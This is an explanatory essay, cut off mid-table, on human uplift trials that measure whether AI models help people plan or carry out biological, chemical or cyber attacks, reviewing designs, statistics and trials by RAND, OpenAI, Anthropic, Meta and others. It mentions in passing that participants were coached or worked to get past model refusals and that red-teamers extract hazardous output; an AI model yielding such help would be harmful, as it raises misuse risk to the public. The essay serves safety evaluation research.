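# Human uplift trials for AI misuse risk: state of the art or state of science?

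## What an uplift trial is and why the law's wording matters

A human uplift trial is a controlled study of how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers give one group the model, leave a comparison group with ordinary resources such as the internet, and assign both the same task. In trials about misuse, the task represents part of a harmful project, such as planning an attack or carrying out a laboratory technique that a weapon-maker would need. AI developers, research institutes and government bodies have run a small number of these trials since 2024.

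The leading models beat human experts on written biology tests, so developers now face the question of whether they must also test if those models help real people do harm. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment of OpenAI's flagship model, gives the model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical virology, as about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model's score leaves out questions it refused and comes from a version that ran without one layer of safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its model Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could provide "significant uplift" to a malicious actor.

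The test score describes the model's answers, but harm would depend on a person who has to ask the right questions, notice the wrong answers and carry out the work. That person may get less out of the model than the score suggests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them. A person may also get more, since a user can spend hours asking several models follow-up questions, while questions in a typical benchmark are asked only once.

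Developers' own commitments also concern what models help people do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) collect some of them in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*: OpenAI committed to tracking whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create biological threats, and Anthropic to identifying models that "significantly help" individuals deploy weapons of mass destruction. Commitments like these set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Determining whether a model has crossed a threshold worded this way requires finding out what people can do with the model that they could not do without it.

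### The parts of a trial

Researchers start from a misuse scenario that specifies who the attacker is, what that person already knows, and which part of the project the model might make easier. The scenario has to be narrow to keep the study manageable, but this limits what researchers can conclude. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift trials. One pointed out that finding no uplift on one pathway to harm does not rule out uplift on pathways the trial didn't test.

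Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a safe task that calls on similar skills, such as cell culture with harmless material. The result is informative only to the extent that performance on the safe task predicts performance on the dangerous one. To test this, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing many tasks along shared dimensions, calculating how similar they are, and checking that performance on the chosen task predicts performance on comparable safe tasks before anyone extends the finding to a dangerous one. Their example of a pass mark is an R² above 0.25, which means that the chosen task accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results on the other safe task. This is a modest bar, since up to three quarters of the variation could still come from something else.

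Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students, professionals or scientists instead. A trial with novices tests whether the model enlarges the pool of people who could attempt the harm, while one with experts tests whether it makes already capable people more dangerous. The result of one is weak evidence about the other. Participants' skill with AI also matters. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of practice. In a trial, participants do much of the elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, records that most interviewees wanted participants to have AI training or prior familiarity when the aim is to measure the most a model can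 do. However, people who have just learned to use a chatbot may forget that they can also search the web.

Researchers then choose at random who gets the model. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated or technical ones might pick the AI, and their group would do better even if the model didn't help. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in qualities nobody thought to measure. A difference in results too large to be explained by chance can then be attributed to the model.

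The people with the model form the AI arm, and the others form the control arm. In most trials both arms have the internet, so they differ only in access to the model. Keeping the control arm from using AI is harder than keeping a drug from a control group in medicine. Patients in the control group of a drug trial probably cannot get the drug, as one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues, but anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore blocked AI models on the laptops they handed out and on the network. Researchers must also choose which version of the model to supply. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so a trial of it tests the model and its safeguards together. Testing a version without safeguards shows how much ability the safeguards have to hold back.

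Graders then score the work against criteria that the researchers fixed beforehand, without knowing which arm each participant was in. This blinded scoring keeps graders' opinions of AI from affecting the marks, but participants still know whether they have a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues note that no placebo for a language model exists. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from participants' confidence or disappointment.

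Finally, the researchers compare the arms. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. Without it, a good result in the AI arm could mean either that people and the model worked well together or that people just copied the model's answers. Both are worrying in a misuse assessment, but they lead to different forecasts. If people only copied answers, a better model should improve their results almost automatically.

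### Why the control arm has the internet

If 40% of the AI arm completes the task, we can learn almost nothing about the model from that figure alone, because textbooks, videos and discussion forums might have brought the same people to 40%. Uplift is whatever the model adds to what people could do with those resources. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the difference between an AI group and a web-search group as an indication of "marginal risk", the risk that the model adds to what existing resources already pose. A control arm with no resources would exaggerate the marginal risk, because the comparison would credit the model with help that people could also get from a search engine.

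Other comparisons are possible, and each measures something different. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues about control groups with access to human experts or to other software. Even internet access is no longer a fixed baseline, because search engines now place AI-written answers above their results. Zhang and colleagues had to send their control participants to a search tab that leaves those answers out. An uplift figure means little unless the researchers also report what the control group was allowed to use.

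*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for this kind of study, avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes an improvement, and AI access can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. It prefers "treatment effect", the neutral term from statistics. "Uplift" has still become the usual name in AI policy, and it is harmless as long as readers remember that measured uplift can be zero or negative.

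### Reading the result

An invented example shows how researchers express the comparison. A hundred novices take part, 50 in each arm. In the control arm 10 succeed (20%), compared with 20 in the AI arm (40%).

The risk difference is one rate minus the other: 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points. For every 100 such novices who get the model, about 20 more succeed. The risk ratio is one rate divided by the other: 40% ÷ 20% = 2, so success is twice as common with the model. ("Risk" is a borrowing from medicine, where the event that researchers count is usually an illness. Here the event is success at the task.)

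Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a ratio of this kind as the main measure, partly because it has no unit and can be compared across tasks with different scoring. On its own, it can mislead. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give a risk ratio of 2, though the second produces forty times as many extra successes. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has made an impossible task possible. In a small trial it may only mean that the control arm was unlucky, so it helps to have the raw counts too.

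A second hundred novices would not produce exactly the same counts. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range around the result. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the risk difference in the example, a standard approximation gives

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.20 ± 0.175,

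or roughly 2.5 to 37.5 percentage points. The matching interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.04 to 3.8. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. So the results fit a model that hardly helps at all, and they fit one that almost quadruples the success rate.

A test of statistical significance starts by assuming that the model makes no difference, so the same 30 people would have succeeded anyway and random assignment happened to put 20 of them in the AI arm. Under that assumption, the probability that chance would produce a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 10, in either direction, is about 0.049. This probability is the P value, calculated here with Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible splits. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its P value is below 0.05, so the invented trial just qualifies. The P value is not the probability that the model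 is harmless, and it does not measure the size of the effect.

With only 10 people per arm and the same success rates (2 successes against 4), the risk ratio is still 2, but the interval widens to about 0.5 to 8.6 and the P value rises to 0.63. A report of "no significant difference" would be accurate but not reassuring, because the same data are compatible with an eightfold effect. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers who claim safety to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every effect large enough to matter.

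Experts disagree about the threshold for statistical significance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets it at 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. The invented trial would miss that threshold by a wide margin. Vaccaro and colleagues keep 0.05 and worry more about false negatives, since overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. They ask for 95% statistical power, meaning a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of safety concern if it exists. A large enough trial can meet both the 0.005 threshold and the 95% power requirement. The choice matters a great deal for a small trial, and for misuse Vaccaro and colleagues' view seems sounder, because almost any model would pass a small trial with a strict threshold.

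### Desk, laboratory, benchmark and red team

Uplift trials are either desk-based, where participants produce a written plan, a protocol or a set of answers, or laboratory-based, where they do the physical work. The distinction matters because hands-on work requires tacit knowledge, which people normally acquire through years of practice. Someone who has never handled cells cannot keep them alive just by having a correct protocol. A desk-based trial can therefore show that a model gives people knowledge they lacked, even when they still lack the skill to use it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a small pilot study and states that earlier work had mostly examined hypothetical attack scenarios or written protocols. Laboratory trials are also incomplete, because success in the laboratory is not evidence that a person could plan an attack or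 obtain the materials.

Both kinds differ from a benchmark, in which the model alone answers a fixed set of questions. Benchmarks are usually automatic, and a developer can repeat them on each new model, whereas a new trial needs a new group of people. The 61% virology score is a benchmark result, and the experts' 21.6% allows a comparison between the model and experts. The experts are easy to mistake for a control arm, but an uplift trial compares people who have the model with similar people who do not.

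Red-teaming is closer to a trial because people take part. Testers, often specialists, deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output or to get past its safeguards, sometimes by acting out a misuse. They can find rare, worst-case failures that a trial with ordinary novices would miss. But red-teaming normally lacks a control group. If a red team extracts a hazardous instruction, that proves the model will supply it, but doesn't show whether an hour of searching would have found the same thing. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team reports rarely include such a baseline and that the exercises tend to stop once harmful text appears, before anyone learns whether a user could act on it.

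The labels "red-team exercise" and "controlled study" overlap. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of biological evaluations lists a 2024 RAND study as both. A study's title is therefore a poor guide to what it measured, and a control arm is the feature to look for.

### Why the law's wording matters

Whether a developer has to run an uplift trial depends on the law's wording as well as the trial's scientific merit. Safety laws often require methods at a stated level of maturity rather than naming particular tests, which would soon be out of date. Because uplift trials are a new method, the same trial could be optional under a law that asks for methods most practitioners accept and have proved in use, but compulsory under one that asks for whatever the latest scientific knowledge calls for. The EU's AI Act, which obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them,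 uses the phrase "state of the art". A similar phrase is the middle level of a three-level scale in German safety law.

So a developer whose model beats the experts needs to know what level of maturity uplift trials have reached. If they meet the level the law requires, the developer also needs to know whether the burden of running one could still excuse relying on benchmarks and red-teaming instead.

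## Trials of planning and knowledge tasks

Researchers began with desk-based trials, which need no laboratory. The two that appeared in early 2024 found no statistically significant benefit from access to a model. Most of those since 2025 have found large benefits, with average scores in the AI arm around twice those in the control arm or higher. Models improved over this period, but researchers also changed the task, the participants and the safeguards on the model from one trial to the next. All of these affect the results, so the difference between earlier and later trials doesn't show how fast models improved.

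### Two trials of 2023 models

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the American research institute RAND, reports a trial in which twelve teams of three played non-state attackers and planned a biological attack. The teams were split evenly across four scenarios, including one with a doomsday cult and one with a private military company. Four teams, one per scenario, had only the internet. The other eight also had one of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. The models kept their safeguards, but every team received a short guide to using them that included advice on getting past refusals.

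Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately, met to hear the lowest and highest scorers explain their ratings, and then scored again. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational ratings into a "viability" score by taking the geometric mean, the square root of their product. This penalises lopsided plans, which is reasonable because an attack with excellent logistics still fails if its biology is hopeless. One team's plan earned 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability was √(4.50 × 1.25) = 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

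Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. This 0.22-point difference had a P value of 0.64, so chance could easily have produced it. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the twelve published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better for teams with a model. No plan reached 7, where the "satisfactory" part of the scale starts.

Refusals are part of the explanation. One of the models declined so many detailed questions that its teams went back to searching the web. The other answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. Who was on a team also seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams outside the main comparison, all with a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or AI, and they produced the worst and third-worst of the fifteen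 plans. The third, made up of people skilled at getting past safeguards, scored highest, at 5.24. However, only four experts rated that plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar drop would have put it behind the best regular team's plan, which scored 5.11. The team's biology score also came mainly from careful reading of academic papers rather than from the model.

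RAND had no model of its own to release, so no decision about safeguards depended on the result. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning a biological attack, and they recommended larger tests and continued monitoring. Twelve teams are too few to support such a general conclusion.

The interval includes a gain of most of a point, and a model's refusals provide little evidence about its knowledge.

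OpenAI ran a larger trial, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), that tested individuals instead of teams. It recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Participants worked through five tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a real plan. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and the median participant finished in about three.

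The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals. So if the experts gained more than the students, the trial cannot show whether the reason was their expertise or the missing safeguards.

Specialists from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, which measured whether an answer contained every key step, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. On a similar scale for completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. Participants with the model were no faster, and their answers were no more inventive. OpenAI reported that none of the differences were statistically significant and called the result "at most a mild uplift".

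OpenAI intended the trial as a "tripwire" to signal when a model required caution. But it could not say how large a gain would be dangerous, so it had not decided in advance what result would trigger the tripwire. It provisionally treated a score of 8 out of 10 as concerning. More people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it on almost every task, but these differences were not significant either.

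### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

The finding of "not significant" depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. Twenty tests of a useless drug, each with the usual threshold of 0.05, should produce about one false positive. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI tested each measure on each task in each group. Five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 tests, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, without a correction.

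The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that this footnote undermined the reassuring headline. The correction is meant for studies in which a researcher tries many comparisons and reports whichever one works. OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether access to a model makes people more accurate, and one test would have answered it. Marcus thought the error was probably inadvertent but had led OpenAI to understate the risk.

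The correction reduced the trial's statistical power. Suppose GPT-4 improved scores by half a standard deviation, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. With 25 people per arm, a single one-sided test at 0.05 would detect it a little more than half the time. At the corrected threshold of 0.001, the chance falls below 10%, so the trial was likely to find nothing significant even if the model helped.

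Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the mark of concern, compared with one of the 25 without it, which he read as a fourfold increase in success. Fisher's exact test gives that split a P value of about 0.35. He also noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to tossing five coins and getting tails every time, a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results are not independent, because the same 50 people did all the tasks. If the stronger experts were assigned to the AI arm by chance, that arm would tend to do better on every task.

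OpenAI mostly answered the objection in the study itself, where it wrote that standard statistical methods are designed to prevent false positives, whereas in a test for dangerous abilities a false negative may do much more harm. It also said that the sample was large enough to detect only very large effects. This concedes a good part of Marcus's case. The correction is defensible for working out which of the many separate measures improved, but not for deciding whether the model helped overall. On that question Marcus was right, and OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by naming total accuracy as its main measure beforehand. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also questioned whether statistical significance is enough to go on at all. Even a statistically significant gain of 0.88 points would not show whether an attack is more likely to succeed.

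### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic tried to decide how much uplift would matter before seeing the result. Its safeguards came in graded sets called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic ran a trial to find out whether Claude Opus 4 was such a model, and described it in May 2025 in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

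Groups of 8 to 10 novices had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable.

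The control group scored an average of 25% (± 13), compared with 63% (± 13) for the group with Opus 4 and 42% (± 11) for the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic calculated the uplift as 2.53× for Opus 4 and 1.70× for Sonnet 4. These figures compare average scores, not success rates. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so all three groups would have scored zero if only workable plans had counted.

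The two thresholds are hard to apply to these results. With the control group at 25%, even a perfect score in the AI arm would give a ratio of only 4×. If the 5× threshold refers to average marks, as the reported 2.53× does, no model could have reached it in this trial. The ratio is also unstable because the trial had so few participants. Taking the two averages at opposite ends of their stated ranges gives ratios from 1.3× (50 ÷ 38) to 6.3× (76 ÷ 12), a range that includes both thresholds.

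Opus 4's result of 2.53× was under the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it close enough that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Deloitte's red-teamers also found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, and the model did much better than its predecessor on long virology tasks. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional". Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* called the launch the first real test of the company's 2023 promise to hold back certain models until it had measures to contain them. The trial was thus one of several pieces of evidence that contributed to a costly decision.

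A few months later, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presented the company's planning trials as an important update to RAND's null result, which it said came from a similar research design. Models had certainly become much better in between. But Anthropic had also removed the safeguards, while RAND's teams had struggled with refusals, which may explain some of the difference in results.

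For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether the model needed ASL-4, the next level up. This time, the participants had PhD-level expertise. They had four days to write a step-by-step protocol for recreating a challenging virus, again with a rubric by Deloitte. Anthropic registered two warning signs in advance: an uplift in average scores above 2×, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 in the AI arm.

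The uplift was 1.97×. The AI arm averaged 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1, which implies about 0.339 for the control arm, so another hundredth of a point in the AI arm would have brought the ratio to the 2× threshold. Participants with the model still averaged 5.8 critical failures. Anthropic decided against ASL-4, citing this trial along with other evaluations and red-teaming. It called its thresholds highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and said it might revise them. That argument has some force, but it would be a mistake to treat 1.97× as a pass, because a small trial can't distinguish it from 2×.

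The same card gives 1.82× for Opus 4 and 1.32× for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the protocol task. But participants in the Opus 4 trial had only two days, and the control group in the later trial scored higher. Anthropic therefore compared each model with its own control group. This is the right way to calculate uplift, but the increase from 1.32× to 1.97× still coincides with a longer time limit as well as better models.

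By the time of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic had rewritten its policy. It no longer assigned each model a safety level, and it put less weight on whether a single evaluation could "rule in" or "rule out" a threshold. Anthropic continued to run trials, using a version of the model without safeguards. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial set of notes on the system card, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, on a protocol task for a challenging virus that other scientists had already described in print. If the rubric still allowed for 18 failures, 4.3 would have triggered one of the two warning signs that Anthropic had registered for Opus 4.5.

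In a second trial, biology PhD graduates constructed scenarios for a catastrophic attack. Every plan had critical shortcomings, including those the model produced alone. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not reach the company's higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic found it hard to be confident either way about known weapons, but applied strong safeguards anyway.

Later in 2026, Anthropic was still running such trials for Claude Mythos 5, on a very small scale. Seven PhD chemists with the model and three with only the internet worked separately on a chemical weapons task. Anthropic reported significant uplift over the internet-only group, but hardly anything can be concluded statistically from a control group of three. It describes the biological test only as five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user. If all five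 teams had the model, this was closer to a graded red-team exercise than to an uplift trial.

The most striking result for Mythos 5 came from an exercise with a beneficial goal. Six PhD-level biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours with the model to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a specialist. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If the two kinds of team were equally good, such a ranking would come up about one time in five, so the result is consistent with that reading but far from proof of it. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but the exercise had no team without the model for comparison.

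Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. It released the general-use version, Claude Fable 5, with new filters that restrict advanced biology. Numerical multiples had visibly influenced the decisions on Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. For Mythos 5, the company relied more on expert judgement of what the model could replace.

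Other developers have published less. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed a trial for Anthropic and "None" for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, x.AI and Zhipu AI. The list omits OpenAI's 2024 trial, so it seems to cover only the models that were current at the time.

### Novices with several models at once

Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, found the largest effect in an independent trial. They gave novices access to several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which was added halfway through. The models kept their ordinary safeguards. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks and had up to 13 hours for the longest.

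Ten participants without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between having the models and having only the internet. Each person's answers with the models could therefore be compared with their own answers without them, which removes differences in ability. The other 47 participants had scientific training and could program, and most of them did a single coding task in one arm. Because the many written answers came from only ten people, they are a less certain guide to novices in general than their number suggests.

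Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the interval is for an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 20% means odds of 0.25. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. That is roughly three and a half times as high, but the assisted novices still got most answers wrong. The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gain.

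The benefit varied widely between tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without them, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts outscored the assisted novices on a molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so these comparisons do not show that novices with models would outperform experts with models.

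On one set of long virology tasks, the models brought no benefit, with the AI arm scoring 53.4% and the control arm 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests. If they are right about the paper, much of the models' benefit comes from helping people find the right source, and the measured uplift will depend on how much of that work the researchers do for the control arm.

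Models tended to score higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, a model alone reached 49.2%, almost twice the assisted novices' score. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. However, some participants had found questions from that test online, and the researchers ended its data collection early. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and people who second-guess a model that knows more than they do can lower its score.

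Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. They inferred this from what participants wrote, so the figure may include people who never met a refusal. The result still suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 rarely hindered these tasks. Neither Scale AI nor SecureBio was deciding whether to release a model. They called on developers either to show that their models do not make dangerous biology easier or to strengthen the safeguards.

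### Protocol writing and hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a similar result on a different measure in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. This figure compares how many people wrote a feasible protocol, whereas Anthropic's multiples compare average marks, so the two should not be ranked against each other.

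*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the best-known trial outside biology, which Meta ran on its Llama 3 model. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices, tried to complete one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a second of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3. Neither the experts nor the novices completed significantly more stages of the attack with the model. Everyone used the model second, so practice should have improved their results with it, which makes the lack of improvement more informative. But if the second challenge was slightly harder than intended, it could have hidden a real gain. Meta also had pairs of participants spend six hours planning a chemical or biological attack, and again found no significant uplift. Like the results of the RAND and OpenAI trials, these apply to models that developers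 have long since surpassed.

### The trials side by side

| Trial | Participants and time | Safeguards | Main result | Sponsor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 12 teams of three; up to 80 hours each | On | 0.22 points lower with a model, on a 9-point scale (P = 0.64) | None to make; advised monitoring |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students; 5 hours | Off for experts, on for students | Accuracy up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10; not significant after correction | More research on thresholds |
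| Meta, Llama 3 (hacking), 2024 | 62 employees | On | No significant uplift | Released the model |
| Anthropic, Opus 4, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 novices; 2 days | Off | 2.53× (63% against 25%) | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5, 2025 | PhD-level experts; 4 days | Off where needed | 1.97×; 5.8 critical failures | No ASL-4 safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Non-experts | Not compared here | Almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol | None to make |
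| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices; up to 13 hours | On | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | None to make; urged stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 2026 | Biology PhD graduates | Off | No attack scenario without critical shortcomings | Strong safeguards; higher threshold not crossed |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 (chemistry), 2026 | 7 chemists with the model, 3 without | Off | Uplift mostly moderate | New filters; higher threshold not crossed |

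## Trials in biology laboratories

The recent desk-based trials show that a model can help people write a much better plan, but not whether those people could carry it out. If the laboratory work requires tacit knowledge that novices lack, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, they will fail however good their instructions are, and the large effects measured in desk-based trials overstate the danger. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it would worry less about models if a lack of tacit knowledge stopped every novice, and that checking this would require large-scale evidence from actual laboratory work.

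Test scores suggested that models might supply some of this know-how. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model that diagnoses failed experiments better than a specialist could plausibly help a novice whose cells keep dying, but researchers had to test this with novices in a laboratory.

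### The pilots

In 2024, Anthropic ran a trial in which eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, and when a control group succeeds at nearly everything, a model has little room to improve on it. Anthropic took the good results as a hint that tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than many had suggested. That is a fair interpretation for basic techniques, but the trial provides little evidence about harder ones.

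*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with the model and three without it. A chemical test confirmed the intended product for three people with the model and two without it.

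Such a small difference could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test on the first-attempt results gives a P value of about 0.52. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't measure how well people do when working alone.

The Los Alamos researchers learned more from watching people use the models. In preliminary runs, volunteers had a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and speech, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but its answers were so long that participants lost time reading them. The researchers concluded that a good task is one that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, because otherwise the AI arm has no room to do better. But a task that hard may also be too hard for the AI arm.

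The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also done laboratory studies. It reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. UK AISI gives neither the number of participants nor any results for a control arm, so its summary does not establish uplift. Use and success could also be linked even if the model did not help, because motivated people probably ask more questions and work harder.

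### The Active Site trial

The first large laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, recruited 153 people for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and they averaged about 115 on a reasoning test with a norm of 100, so they were not average members of the public.

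Hong and colleagues set five tasks: pipetting as a warm-up, culturing cells, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The middle three made up the "core" sequence, because building a virus from its genetic sequence requires all three skills. The researchers kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody could combine the products into something dangerous.

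Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and learn to use the equipment without a teacher. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The control arm could read online forums but not post on them, which prevented anyone from asking an expert for help.

The 77 people in the AI arm could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and they gained access to GPT-5 two weeks before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Refusals are therefore less likely to explain a weak result in this trial than in RAND's trial of attack planning. All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before they were randomly assigned to an arm.

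Several precautions make the trial more credible than the pilots. Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main outcome before participants started. They registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before they knew who was in which arm. Participants submitted samples under secret codes, and staff measured the samples in batches that mixed the two arms. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the laboratory work had ended, and they replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small counts. They were still blind to the arms when they made these changes, so they could not have chosen either one to favour a particular result.

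The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the study. The Forum's members are AI developers, which had an obvious interest in a reassuring result, and staff from several of them helped design and run the study. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the blinding left them little opportunity to influence the scores.

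### Results

Four people in the AI arm completed the core sequence, compared with five in the control arm. The trial gives no evidence that models increased completion (P = 0.76), and little evidence that they did not, because the interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the AI arm would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put the AI arm ahead.

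| Task | AI arm (77 people) | Control arm (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
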